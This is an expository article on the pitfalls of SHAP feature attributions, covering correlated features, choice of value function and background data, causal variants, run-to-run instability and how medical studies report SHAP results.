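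Correlated features can share credit even when they aren't exact copies. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, simulated the model f = x1 + 2x2 + 3x3 with normally distributed features that average 0, for a case in which all three equal 1. The marginal scores are 1, 2 and 3. If x2 and x3 have equal variances and a correlation of ρ, their conditional scores are 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. These are 2.4 and 2.6 at a correlation of 0.8, and both are 2.5 at a correlation of 1.

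### The case against both value functions

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between the two value functions a catch-22. The conditional version credits features that the model doesn't use. It also needs a second model, of how the features vary together for every possible subset, to explain the original model.

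A less obvious drawback of the conditional version is that adding a redundant column can change the scores of the other features. Kumar and colleagues prove this in general, and the AND model from the first section is an example. With two fair coins a and b that both came up 1, each scored 3/8. If we add c, an exact copy of b, the score of a rises to 5/12, while b and c get 1/6 each. Together the two copies get 1/3, which is less than b had alone, even though c adds no information.

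The total can also move the other way. If the model is a OR b, which outputs 1 when at least one coin is 1, each feature scores 1/8 without the copy. With the copy, a falls to 1/12 and the two copies together rise to 1/6. Kumar and colleagues point out that this could affect a fairness audit. If b is a sensitive attribute and c is a harmless-looking column that matches it perfectly, two auditors could get different figures for the same model, depending on whether they counted c as a feature.

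The marginal version avoids crediting unused features, but it evaluates the model on combinations that don't occur. Suppose a dataset contains x1, x2 and their product as a third column. Replacing only the third column produces a row in which the product is wrong. Such rows don't appear in the training data, so the model's outputs on them are largely guesswork, but the scores still depend on those outputs. Slack and colleagues, cited by Kumar and colleagues, exploited this by building models that discriminated on realistic cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so that the SHAP explanations looked fair.

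Kumar and colleagues also argue that people usually want to know why one thing happened and not another, and explain it by a few selected causes. SHAP instead compares the prediction with the average prediction, which may not be the output for any actual case, and then averages over every subset of features. They borrow an example about beetles whose wings grow longer at certain temperatures if they carry either of two mutations. According to the philosopher Peter Lipton, people prefer to cite the temperature because it was necessary and neither mutation was.

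SHAP does better on this example than one might expect, because it ranks the preferred cause, the temperature, first. However, it still gives scores to the other two features. If the temperature and the two mutations are treated as independent coin flips, then for a long-winged beetle with only the first mutation, the temperature scores about 0.42, the first mutation 0.29 and the absence of the second −0.08.

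A product model strengthens the objection. If f is x1 times x2 and both features are independent with a mean of 0, SHAP always divides the prediction equally between them. When x1 is 10 and x2 is 0.1, the prediction is 1 and each feature scores 1/2. The scores don't show the hundredfold difference between the two values, though the equal split is defensible because setting either feature to its average would make the output 0.

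### Choosing the value function by purpose

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is better than the other. They distinguish a feature of a real person, such as weight, from the number a program receives as input. Weight and body mass index move together in real people, but somebody can change one input to the program and leave the other alone, and the output depends only on the inputs. They conclude that to find out what an input does, one should set it to a value and let the others vary as they normally would, as the marginal version does.

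On this view, Lundberg and Lee's shortcut was right and their official definition was wrong. Janzing and colleagues warn against trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately. Their argument is convincing if the goal is to explain the algorithm, but it does not help somebody who uses a model to learn about a disease.

In a reply to Kumar and colleagues, Chen and colleagues defended having two versions, one "true to the model" and the other "true to the data", and tested one use of each.

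The first was a logistic regression that predicted defaults on LendingClub loans. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value and then changed up to ten of them to their average values, one after another. The marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than the conditional one. This result was almost guaranteed, because the log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so a feature's marginal score is exactly the amount by which the log odds fall when that feature moves to its average. The test confirms that marginal scores describe the formula, but it doesn't show that applicants could act on them. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) makes the related objection that being true to the model detaches the model from the setting in which people use it, which is unhelpful for judging its effect on real populations.

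For the second test, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with leukemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes at every position in the ranking, because they also gave credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. A scientist choosing genes for further experiments would want those genes included.

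The same property can help with audits. A conditional score can show when a model relies on a sensitive attribute through correlated features, even though the developers removed the attribute itself. Chen and colleagues note that a simple check of correlations could also find such proxies.

Marginal scores still depend on outputs for impossible inputs, even when the user's purpose is clear. Choosing by purpose also does not address the argument about selective explanations. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as a source of controversy and reports results for both versions. A possible compromise, proposed in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023), is to split each score so that users can see the model's own behaviour and the dependence between features separately.

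### A chain in which only the last feature is needed

Exact copies are interchangeable, so an equal split at least looks fair. In many datasets, though, one feature makes the others unnecessary and not the reverse. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, use a chain in which X1 feeds X2, X2 feeds X3, and X3 feeds the outcome Y. Each step adds fresh random noise:

X2 = X1 + noise, X3 = X2 + noise, Y = X3 + noise

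X1 and the three noise terms each have a variance of 1. X1 and X2 affect Y only through X3, so anyone who knows X3 can ignore them.

Zheng and Raskutti divide up the model's accuracy and not a single prediction. The value of a set of features is the reduction in mean squared error that it makes possible. With no features, the error is 4, the variance of Y. Knowing X1 removes one source of variation and leaves an error of 3. Knowing X2 leaves 2, and knowing X3 leaves 1, whatever else is known. Each feature's contribution is the drop in error when it joins:

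| Order of joining | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X1, X3, X2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X2, X1, X3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X2, X3, X1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X3, X1, X2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X3, X2, X1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 2/6 | 5/6 | 11/6 |

The averages add up to 3, the total reduction in error. X1 and X2 together get 7/6, more than a third of the total, although X3 alone achieves the whole reduction. Their credit comes from orders where they join before X3.

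The same table also applies to a single prediction. The best model for this chain is f = X3. For a case with X1 = 1, X2 = 2 and X3 = 3, the conditional SHAP values are again 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, and the contributions in each order match the table. The marginal SHAP values are 0, 0 and 3. For ordinary SHAP, switching to the marginal version therefore removes the surplus credit here, if training has found the formula that uses only X3. With limited data, a flexible model may well put some weight on X1 and X2.

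### Taking the smallest contribution

MinShap uses the same table but puts the minimum in the last row instead of the average. In the chain, the smallest contributions are 0 for X1, 0 for X2 and 1 for X3, so MinShap selects only X3. The method is meant for deciding which features to keep, and its scores no longer add up to the total.

The method defines a redundant feature as one that adds nothing when all the others are known. A feature can contribute nothing in some order and still be needed, so its minimum contribution across orders identifies redundancy only if the data satisfy a condition that Zheng and Raskutti call null monotonicity. Under this condition, a feature that adds nothing to some set of features also adds nothing to any larger set that includes those features. They derive the condition by assuming that the outcome does not influence any of the features and that no effects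 cancel so exactly that related variables look independent.

Some ordinary situations violate the condition. Suppose a thermometer's reading is the room temperature plus the sensor's own heat, and the outcome depends on the room temperature, which nobody recorded. The sensor's heat is useless for predicting the outcome by itself, but subtracting it from the reading gives the room temperature. Its smallest contribution is zero, so MinShap would drop it even though the model's predictions depend on it.

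In practice, MinShap samples some of the possible feature orders, fits a model at each step and keeps a feature only if its smallest estimated contribution exceeds a threshold set by a statistical test. Zheng and Raskutti simulated four kinds of data with 20 features and 3,000 cases, and repeated each simulation 100 times with 50 sampled orders. MinShap chose the right features more accurately than three standard methods: the lasso, LOCO (which measures how much the error grows when a feature is left out) and a test called GCM. Its choices were also more consistent across runs than those of LOCO and GCM. Running LOCO repeatedly on subsamples closed most of the gap but took much longer.

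None of those three methods is SHAP, so the simulations don't show how much MinShap improves on the usual practice of ranking features by mean absolute SHAP value. Results on real data were mixed:

| Dataset and model | Method | Features kept | Prediction error | Consistency (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wine quality, boosted trees | MinShap | 4 of 11 | 0.4045 | 1.00 |
| | LOCO | the same 4 | 0.4027 | 0.69 |
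| California house values, random forest | MinShap | 3 of 8 | 0.3456 | 1.00 |
| | GCM | 7 of 8 | 0.3162 | 0.95 |

On the wine data, MinShap found the same features as LOCO, and did so more reliably. On the housing data, it kept only income, latitude and longitude. The error was about 9% higher than with the seven features GCM selected, so some of the features MinShap dropped were evidently useful. Zheng and Raskutti report that MinShap misses more real features when the sample is small or when many features matter, and they offer less strict versions for those cases.

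*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) later tested MinShap on harder data and compared it with SAGE, which divides up a model's accuracy by averaging, as in the chain table. On chains like the one above, SAGE credited the intermediate features and MinShap did not. But when the outcome depended on products of two features, MinShap gave every feature a score of zero, because neither feature in a pair was useful without the other. It also scored every feature zero when each real cause had a very close proxy. A real cause adds little once its proxy is known, and taking the minimum of several noisy estimates reduces that small contribution to zero.

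The earlier simulations also included products of features. But in the one that Zheng and Raskutti call linear, each feature in a product was either correlated with its partner or had a separate effect, so it carried some information alone. MinShap is therefore a reasonable filter for redundant features when the sample is large and few features matter, but a poor one when features have their effects mainly in combination.

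### Five ways for a feature not to matter

X1 is unnecessary for predicting Y in the chain, but raising X1 would raise Y. Whether it matters depends on the question. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish five meanings of the claim that a feature does not matter, which they call kinds of null importance. The last column applies each to X1, taking f = X3 as the model:

| Kind | The feature does not matter if | X1 in the chain |
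|---|---|---|
| Functional | changing it never changes the model's output | does not matter |
| Marginal | it is statistically independent of the outcome | matters |
| Conditional | it adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known | does not matter |
| Risk-based | leaving it out does not raise the lowest error that the chosen type of model can reach | does not matter |
| Causal | intervening on it does not change the outcome | matters |

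The marginal and conditional kinds in this table concern the outcome and are different from SHAP's marginal and conditional value functions. Logical relevance, the critics' standard in the last section, is a sixth meaning and concerns what guarantees one particular prediction.

A feature can be irrelevant in the conditional sense but not in the risk-based one. Suppose the outcome is the square of x1 and a second column already contains that square. The column adds no information beyond x1, but a linear model still needs it because a linear function of x1 cannot reproduce the square.

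A SHAP value of zero for one prediction does not establish any of the five, because positive and negative contributions can cancel, as they did for x1 in the two-feature model. Raskutti and colleagues show that the same holds for causal versions of the Shapley value, where an irrelevant feature always gets a zero but a relevant one can get a zero too. They add that they do not claim such cancellation is common.

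A score of zero in every possible case is much better evidence that a feature has no effect than a zero in a single case. Herren and colleagues show that SHAP values can be written as sums of separate effects, one for each set of features. If the features are independent, these effects are uncorrelated, so they can cancel in some cases but not in all. A feature that always scores zero therefore has no functional effect on the model when the features are independent.

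That inference can fail when features are correlated. Suppose f = x1 − x2 and x2 is an exact copy of x1. The output is 0 for every real case, so the conditional scores are always 0, even though the formula uses both features. Whichever value function the analyst uses, SHAP explains the model's output, but four of the five kinds concern the actual outcome. A score of zero in every case is therefore not evidence about those four unless the model has captured how the outcome behaves.

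### Giving correlated features one score

A simple remedy is to give each group of correlated features a single score. In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) treat each group as one player and apply Shapley's formula to the groups. The group scores still add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, and the other Shapley properties hold for the groups.

Grouping solves the problem of the copied column in the AND model. If b and its copy c form one group, the group and a each score 3/8, as b and a did without the copy. Adding the separate scores of b and c would give only 1/3. Jullum and colleagues prove that the two calculations agree if the groups are independent and the model, unlike the AND model, is a sum of separate functions, one for each group.

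Having fewer players also reduces computation. Putting 50 features into five groups cuts the number of terms in the formula by a factor of more than ten trillion. It also shortens the explanation, which addresses the complaint that every feature gets a score more directly than most remedies do.

The analyst has to choose the groups in advance. Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features either by meaning, such as everything about a home's location, or by how strongly they depend on one another. They acknowledge that there is no gold standard and recommend trying several groupings. This is sensible for the analyst, but it leaves the reader with several sets of scores and no rule for choosing among them.

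A group score also hides the role of each feature in the group. In the fairness audit, grouping the sensitive attribute with its proxy would hide whether the model used the attribute itself. In the chain, a group of all three features would get the whole reduction of 3. Grouping works best when nobody needs to distinguish the members, for example when an engineer has derived dozens of columns from one measurement.

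### Using knowledge of what causes what

Ordinary SHAP gives equal weight to every order in which features can be added. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, object that this forces equally informative features to share credit even if one is known to cause the other. They drop the symmetry property, keep the other three, and count only the orders that place known causes before their effects.

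An analyst can put causes first, which favors root causes, or put effects first, which favors immediate ones. In the chain, putting causes first leaves only the order in the first row of the table, so X1, X2 and X3 each score 1. Putting effects first leaves only the last row, so X3 scores 3 and the others score 0. The second option removes the redundant features, while the first gives X1 three times its ordinary credit. Causal order therefore makes an explanation sparse only if the analyst also decides which end of the chain deserves the credit.

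This method can work without a full causal graph. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earned over $50,000. They specified only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict several of the later features. The asymmetric value is useful to someone investigating discrimination, but it doesn't show that the model relies heavily on the column for sex.

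*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) keeps all the orders in which features can join but changes the value function. When a feature becomes known, the new function accounts for what would happen to the other features if somebody set it to that value in the real world. Setting a feature changes its effects but not its causes, so the value function no longer treats all features equally, although the orders of joining still do.

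In the exact-copy example, the scores depend heavily on how the two features are causally related. The model is again f = x1. Each cell gives the score of x1, which the model uses, then the score of x2, which it ignores. The asymmetric column places causes before their effects and uses the conditional value function, as Frye and colleagues do.

| Why x1 and x2 match | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
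|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 causes x2 | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| x2 causes x1 | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| a hidden factor causes both | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 |
| each influences the other | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Marginal and conditional scores do not take causal structure into account. Asymmetric scores are the same whether two features, x1 and x2, share a hidden cause or influence each other. Heskes and colleagues consider this a fault, because changing x2 would not affect x1 if a hidden factor caused both. Their causal scores do distinguish the two cases, but users must provide a partial causal order and specify whether features at the same level share a hidden cause or influence each other.

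Heskes and colleagues illustrate the practical difference with bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On October 10 and December 3, 2012, the temperature was about 13°C, and their model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal scores attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal scores also gave credit to the season, reflecting that 13°C is cool for October and mild for December. This is closer to how a person would explain the two days, but Heskes and colleagues leave it to future user studies to test whether it helps people in practice.

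Asymmetric scores can also be unstable. For example, a model might output 1 when exactly one of two independent coins is 1. When the output is 1, ordinary SHAP gives each coin 1/4. If an analyst then declares that the first coin precedes the second, with a causal effect of zero strength, the asymmetric scores become 0 and 1/2, even though the data and the model haven't changed. Kumar and colleagues regard this sensitivity to prior knowledge as a serious limitation.

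Causal knowledge doesn't necessarily remove credit from redundant features. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) applies causal SHAP to a chain in which X feeds M and M feeds Y. When the model predicts Y, causal and ordinary SHAP both give X and M 0.25 each. When it predicts M from X and Y, causal SHAP gives Y 0.125, compared with about 0.19 from ordinary SHAP, because intervening on Y would not change X.

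## One prediction with several different SHAP explanations

Even after an analyst chooses between marginal, conditional and causal scores, a feature's SHAP value still depends on the background data, the number of random samples the software takes and which of several equally accurate models the training happened to produce. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes Shapley values as a family of definitions that depend on the background distribution. An analyst can have a good reason for choosing certain background data but has none for preferring one random seed (the number that starts a program's random number generator) to another, and the seed can change which features rank highest.

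### Explaining the same prediction five times

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on the same predictions to see how much the explanations varied. They used four datasets: German Credit (988 loan applicants), Diabetes (392 patients), ACS Income (45,960 people in Virginia) and Give Me Some Credit, a larger lending dataset. They tested five classes of model, including tree-based models, a standard neural network and FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables. The main results come from Kernel SHAP, a general-purpose estimator that samples sets of features, run with 100 background cases from the training data.

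Each run had two seeds. One controlled the training and selection of the model, so changing it alone shows the effect of retraining. The other controlled the explainer, mainly by determining which background cases it drew, so changing it alone produces several explanations of the same model. With five seeds, every prediction has ten pairs of explanations to compare.

Retraining generally caused more disagreement than the explainer on German Credit and Diabetes, while the explainer caused more on the two larger datasets. A plausible reason is that a large training set makes the model vary less between retrainings, while 100 background cases are still a small sample, but the study does not establish the cause.

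The next table is for a fixed FT-Transformer, so all the disagreement in it comes from the explainer:

| Dataset | Test cases | Five runs disagree on the top feature | Two runs disagree on the top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 11.4% | 5.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 67.7% | 42.9% |

So on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, an analyst who reran the explanation once would get a different top feature for more than 40% of borrowers.

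### Why the scores look stable when the ranking does not

Suppose one run gives five features the scores 0.300, 0.052, 0.051, 0.050 and 0.049, and a second run gives the same features, in the same order, 0.300, 0.049, 0.050, 0.051 and 0.052. No score changes by more than 0.003, and the straight-line distance between the two lists, the usual measure of how much they differ, is about 0.0045. But different features now rank second and third, so a reader who sees only the top three sees two new features.

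Hwang and colleagues measured such changes with the Jaccard distance between the two top-three sets, which is the fraction of all features in the two sets that are not in both. It is 0 if the sets are the same, 0.5 if one feature has changed, 0.8 if two have and 1 if all three have.

They compared both measures with random baselines. For magnitudes, the baseline splits a fixed total of attribution at random among the features, with most of it going to three of them. For rankings, the baseline is the average distance between two copies of one shared order, each randomly disturbed. They then counted how often two real explanations were further apart than the baseline.

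With at least 100 background cases, the magnitudes exceeded their baseline in at most 0.2% of comparisons for either neural network on any dataset. The top-three sets exceeded their baseline in 49% of comparisons for FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, and in about 26% on German Credit, averaged over four ways of choosing the background cases. Hwang and colleagues call this contrast an "illusion of stability".

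The contrast is real, but the baselines exaggerate it. The ranking baseline for German Credit is 0.298, and the smallest possible change in a top-three set has a distance of 0.5, so every change counts as exceeding the baseline. Random rankings with an average distance of 0.298 must differ in at least 30% of pairs, which is more than the 26% observed. The percentages therefore show how often the top three changed, not that they changed more than random disturbance would predict. How often they change matters more to a borrower who wants to know why they were refused.

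German Credit applicant 187 shows how bad it can get. FT-Transformer gave this person a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. In five runs of SHAP on that one prediction, no two produced the same top three features:

| Feature | Range of scores | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
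| Credit amount | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Duration | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

Even if two runs had differed by the full range on all six features, the distance between these scores would be 0.138. The magnitude baseline for 16 features is about 0.155 under the study's central settings, so these six features alone would not cause the measure to flag this applicant.

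Applicant 187 is an extreme case. For the median applicant, three features ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs. The model's confidence doesn't reliably show which applicants have stable explanations. When a prediction is nearly certain, the scores fluctuate less, but they also tend to be smaller, so small changes can still reorder them. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, several types of model had feature rankings that were at least as unstable for confident predictions as for uncertain ones.

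### How much noise more sampling removes

A marginal SHAP score relative to a set of background cases is the average of the scores relative to each case. Merrick and Taly (2019), in an earlier paper also called *The Explanation Game*, used this fact to calculate confidence intervals for SHAP scores. Their model predicted 210 bike rentals for a certain hour. With 100 background cases, the hour of the day scored −10, with a 95% interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set as background, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1, so the first estimate probably had the wrong sign. Halving the width of such an interval takes four times as many background cases. At the time, the official Kernel SHAP software warned users who supplied more than 100.

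Using more cases does not fix every misleading average. The hour's average score was about 3, far below temperature's 47, even though the hour had the largest score in over 60% of the single-case comparisons. It counted strongly for the prediction in some comparisons and strongly against it in others, so its scores mostly cancelled out.

Hwang and colleagues also varied the size of the background. On Give Me Some Credit, raising it from 100 cases to 1,600 cut the share of changed top-three sets from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using all 313 training cases cut the share to roughly zero. Diabetes has eight features, which form only 256 subsets, and the software could evaluate all of them, so no important source of sampling variation remained. German Credit has 16 features and 65,536 subsets, of which the software evaluated 1,024. Even with the full background, about 9–13% of comparisons still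 differed in most of the settings tested.

These figures probably overstate the problem for people who use tree-based models. The study used general-purpose estimators for every model to keep the comparison even, but the fast version of SHAP for trees does not need to sample sets of features.

Runs can also agree with each other and still be inaccurate. Using cluster centers as background cases made the runs agree closely, but in many settings their scores were further from those based on the full training data. Fixing the explainer's seed likewise makes an estimate repeatable but no more accurate.

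No amount of sampling removes the differences that come from retraining. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that the order of 23% of feature pairs was unstable across 50 models trained on the same data and differing only in their seeds. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared the top five features of retrained models that predict how goods travel. The average Jaccard similarity, where 1 means identical sets, was 0.80 for boosted trees, 0.76 for random forests and 0.38 for a neural network. A value of 0.38 is between the values for two and three shared features.

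The freight study also compared different types of model whose accuracy differed by less than four percentage points. Their rankings of all 47 features correlated strongly, at 0.83 to 0.98, because most features had little importance in every model. But their sets of top five features had an average similarity of 0.44. A correlation over the whole list can therefore hide disagreement about the most important features, as can a measure of magnitude.

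### Changing the comparison group

Background data can also change an explanation when there is no randomness at all. Take one model f, one case x and two sets of background data, D₁ and D₂. By the sum rule,

total of the scores with D₁ = f(x) − average of f over D₁

total of the scores with D₂ = f(x) − average of f over D₂

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels f(x) and leaves

difference between the totals = average of f over D₂ − average of f over D₁

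Pliatsika states this as a lemma in *We need to explain our explanations*. The difference doesn't depend on x, so changing the background shifts the total for every case by the same amount.

Suppose a grading model gives a mark of 0.5 × exam + 0.3 × essay + 0.2 × homework. A student who scores 90 on the exam, 90 on the essay and 75 on homework gets 87, a B+. Since the model is linear, each feature's marginal SHAP value is its weight times the student's score minus the comparison group's average, or weight × (score − average).

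| Comparison group | Group's average exam, essay, homework | Average prediction | Exam score | Essay score | Homework score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing students | 40, 50, 60 | 47 | +25 | +12 | +3 | +40 |
| A+ students | 96, 100, 100 | 98 | −3 | −3 | −5 | −11 |
| A− students | 92, 90, 90 | 91 | −1 | 0 | −3 | −4 |

Every SHAP value is positive and the exam matters most when the student is compared with failing students, but every value is negative and homework matters most when the comparison is with A+ students. The two sets of values have totals that differ by 51, the difference between the groups' average predictions (98 − 47).

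The sum rule fixes only the totals, so individual signs need not flip. An exam mark of 99, for example, would have scored positively against both groups. Hentschel (2026) points out in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* that two groups with the same average prediction can still produce different scores. Another group of students might average 90, 100 and 80, which also gives a prediction of 91. The total would again be −4, but the scores would be 0, −3 and −1, making the essay the main weakness instead of homework.

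Merrick and Taly also use the example of a B+, and recommend comparing the student with those who got an A−, the next grade up. This is sensible if the student wants to know what held the grade down. Merrick and Taly applied the same idea to a borrower with a high income whose predicted risk of default was 0.28. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio each scored 0.00. When they compared the borrower only with accepted applicants, these scored 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the highest score both times, at 0.10 and 0.11.

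### Matching the comparison to a clinical question

Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context*, argue that SHAP's variability does not make it unfit for medicine. They blame misunderstandings of how SHAP fills in unknown features, and argue that the clinical question should determine the method. For a doctor who must justify a decision, they recommend causal versions of the scores if the causal structure is known well enough and the model predicts well. To check whether a patient's result would change if only the patient's sex were different, they recommend marginal scores.

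The paper's example of the second use is a model that outputs 1 for men and 0 for women and ignores whether a patient is eligible for surgery. Marginal scores correctly give all the credit to sex. The paper mistakenly gives sex a score of 1 for a male patient. The score should be 1 minus the share of men in the reference group, because learning that the patient is male raises the expected output from that share to 1.

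The correction matters for an audit. With the same model, sex scores 0.5 if half the reference patients are men, 0.1 if 90% are, and 0 if all are. Ter-Minassian and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a model that outputs 1 only for eligible men, where sex scores zero in an all-male population. A zero score is therefore necessary but not sufficient for this kind of fairness, and an auditor who wants to detect a sex bias needs both sexes among the reference patients.

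The SHAP explanation of a prediction depends on the comparison group. In *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) explained a 74-year-old man's predicted risk of dying within 15 years. When they compared him with the general population, age and sex had the largest scores. When they compared him with other older men, sex no longer contributed, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more. The second explanation is more useful for deciding what he could change, but it doesn't show that age is harmless. Age scores lower because the other men are about as old as he is.

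Chen and colleagues also tested the two backgrounds by replacing each man's most important features with averages. The matched background did much better at identifying features that changed the prediction. However, the averages came from older men, who also made up the matched background, so the test favored it.

*A sex-adjusted 7-biomarker clinical aging clock for translational preventative medicine* takes matching further by comparing each patient with healthy people of about the same age. This suits a question about one patient but makes scores harder to compare between patients, because a 40-year-old's scores and a 70-year-old's are measured from different averages.

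Changing the background data does not always change which variables matter most. In *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022), researchers raised the share of the rarer outcome in a mortality model's background data from 8.8% to 50%. The ranking changed, but the most and least important variables, including age, blood urea nitrogen and oxygen saturation, stayed fairly constant.

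### Unreliable reasons or different questions?

Hwang and colleagues conclude that such variety undermines the expectation that SHAP can reliably identify the reasons for a decision. Applicant 187 is strong evidence for this, because if a bank had run SHAP once and listed the top three features in a letter to the applicant, a second run would have produced a different letter.

Pliatsika argues that a feature's importance depends on the background, meaning the people used for comparison, as well as on the model and the case. Shapley's formula gives a unique answer for a fixed game, but different backgrounds define different games and so different questions. Even with full knowledge of what causes what, somebody would still have to decide whom to compare the person with.

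One of Pliatsika's examples uses a simple rule for auditions. Among people with a muscle score between 50 and 100, all men get a "maybe", but women get one only if their height score is above 50. One woman with a muscle score of 91 and a height score of 47 gets a "no". When she is compared with everyone, her muscle score matters most. Pliatsika then compares her only with people who got a "maybe". Their muscle scores are all in the same range as hers, so muscle contributes nothing and sex becomes the main reason. Working through the stated rules gives about −0.57 for sex and −0.43 for height. Both explanations are correct, but the woman would probably ask why she did not get a "maybe", and only the second explanation answers that.

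SHAP's own documentation supports this view. *Explaining a simple OR function* explains a young boy's survival by comparing him with adult men who died. All the credit goes to his youth because he is compared with those men rather than with a typical person.

This defence is convincing when someone chooses the comparison in advance and states it, but weaker when they can see the results before choosing. Aïvodji and colleagues, cited by Hwang and colleagues, showed that a carefully biased choice of background cases can hide a feature's importance. A lender could defend the resulting explanation as a correct answer to some question, even though no borrower asked that question.

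Hentschel proposes limiting this freedom with a standard background of real cases whose predictions are close to the model's average. The cases aren't drawn at random, so repeating the procedure gives the same background. Pliatsika objects to standard settings in general because they also fix which question the explanation answers, and the user may have a different one. Her objection is fair, but a fixed default would still be better than 100 random rows for an analyst with no particular comparison in mind.

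Differences caused by sampling noise can't be explained as answers to different questions. Pliatsika herself explained three images of handwritten digits twice, each time with 100 randomly chosen background images, and different pixels stood out, an effect she calls "implementation noise". Each random sample technically defines its own game, but nobody wants to know how a digit differs from those particular 100 images. Both runs were meant to answer the same question, so the difference between their results is estimation error.

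Retraining is a harder case, because each explanation may be accurate for its own model. A bank can correctly tell a borrower why its model refused the loan, even if training with another random seed would have produced a model that relied on different features. But a researcher who wants to know what predicts default in general can't rely on one model's ranking if the top features change with the seed.

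## How medical papers, clinicians and engineers read SHAP output

Kim and colleagues based their complaint about the lack of consensus on a count of recent papers. They searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for papers published between April 1 and April 7, 2024, that mentioned both SHAP and machine learning in the title or abstract. They found 38 papers and could read 33 of them.

Of these 33 papers, 84.8% contained a summary plot, but 81.8% had no dependence plot, so their readers could not see in detail how a feature's score changed with its value. Most of the six that had one plotted a single feature without showing which other features it interacted with.

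Many papers displayed only some of their features. Only 15% of these had used a feature selection method, and most of the rest stopped at a round number such as 10, 15 or 20. Ten is a default in the software, so some researchers may never have chosen a number. Only one of the 33 papers applied statistics to its SHAP values. It used them in a principal component analysis, which compresses many variables into a few, and did not test whether the scores were reliable.

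A sample of 33 papers is enough to establish the broad pattern. If the week was typical, the 95% confidence interval is about 69% to 93% for the share of papers with a summary plot and 66% to 91% for the share without a dependence plot. The 15% figure is much less certain because it represents five papers at most. Some of the studies in the search results were not medical, including those on river flow, water treatment and porous plastics. The results also included a review of other people's SHAP studies and an article that a journal later retracted.

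The count also doesn't show that any of these papers reached a wrong conclusion. Cutting a chart at ten features is harmless as a display choice, but not if the paper then calls those ten the important ones.

### A larger review of health-record studies

Caterson, Lewin and Williamson (2024), in *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research*, screened 3,220 publications and examined 76 that used general-purpose explanation methods on tables of patient data. Of these 76 studies, published between February 2017 and June 2023, 63 used SHAP. SHAP therefore dominates among such methods, but we can't tell from this review how common it is in health research as a whole, because the review left out studies that used none of them. SHAP's use grew quickly, since an earlier review by Payrovnaziri and colleagues, covering 2009 to 2019, found only five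 studies with methods of this kind, and none used SHAP.

Researchers in the larger sample also seldom looked at interactions, and only eight studies used SHAP dependence plots to show them. Thirty used SHAP to explain predictions for individual patients. The rest, about half of the SHAP studies, described the model only in general.

Caterson and colleagues also found that only one of the studies using SHAP or LIME reported the settings it used. Without those settings, readers can't repeat the explanation or judge how much sampling noise it contains. The omission matters less for boosted trees and random forests, the most popular models in these studies, if the researchers used the fast version of SHAP for trees.

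All but two of the 76 studies explained only the researchers' final model or models, so readers cannot tell whether an equally accurate model would have ranked the features differently. Some studies compared SHAP's ranking with permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling a feature's values increases a model's error. The two rankings often differed, and the authors said little about it.

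### Reading the model as if it were the world

Most of the health-record studies valued explanations as an aid to causal reasoning, especially for COVID-19, when doctors knew little about the disease. SHAP was not designed for that purpose. A SHAP value describes what changed a model's prediction, and the model may rely on features that don't affect the outcome, even when its predictions are accurate.

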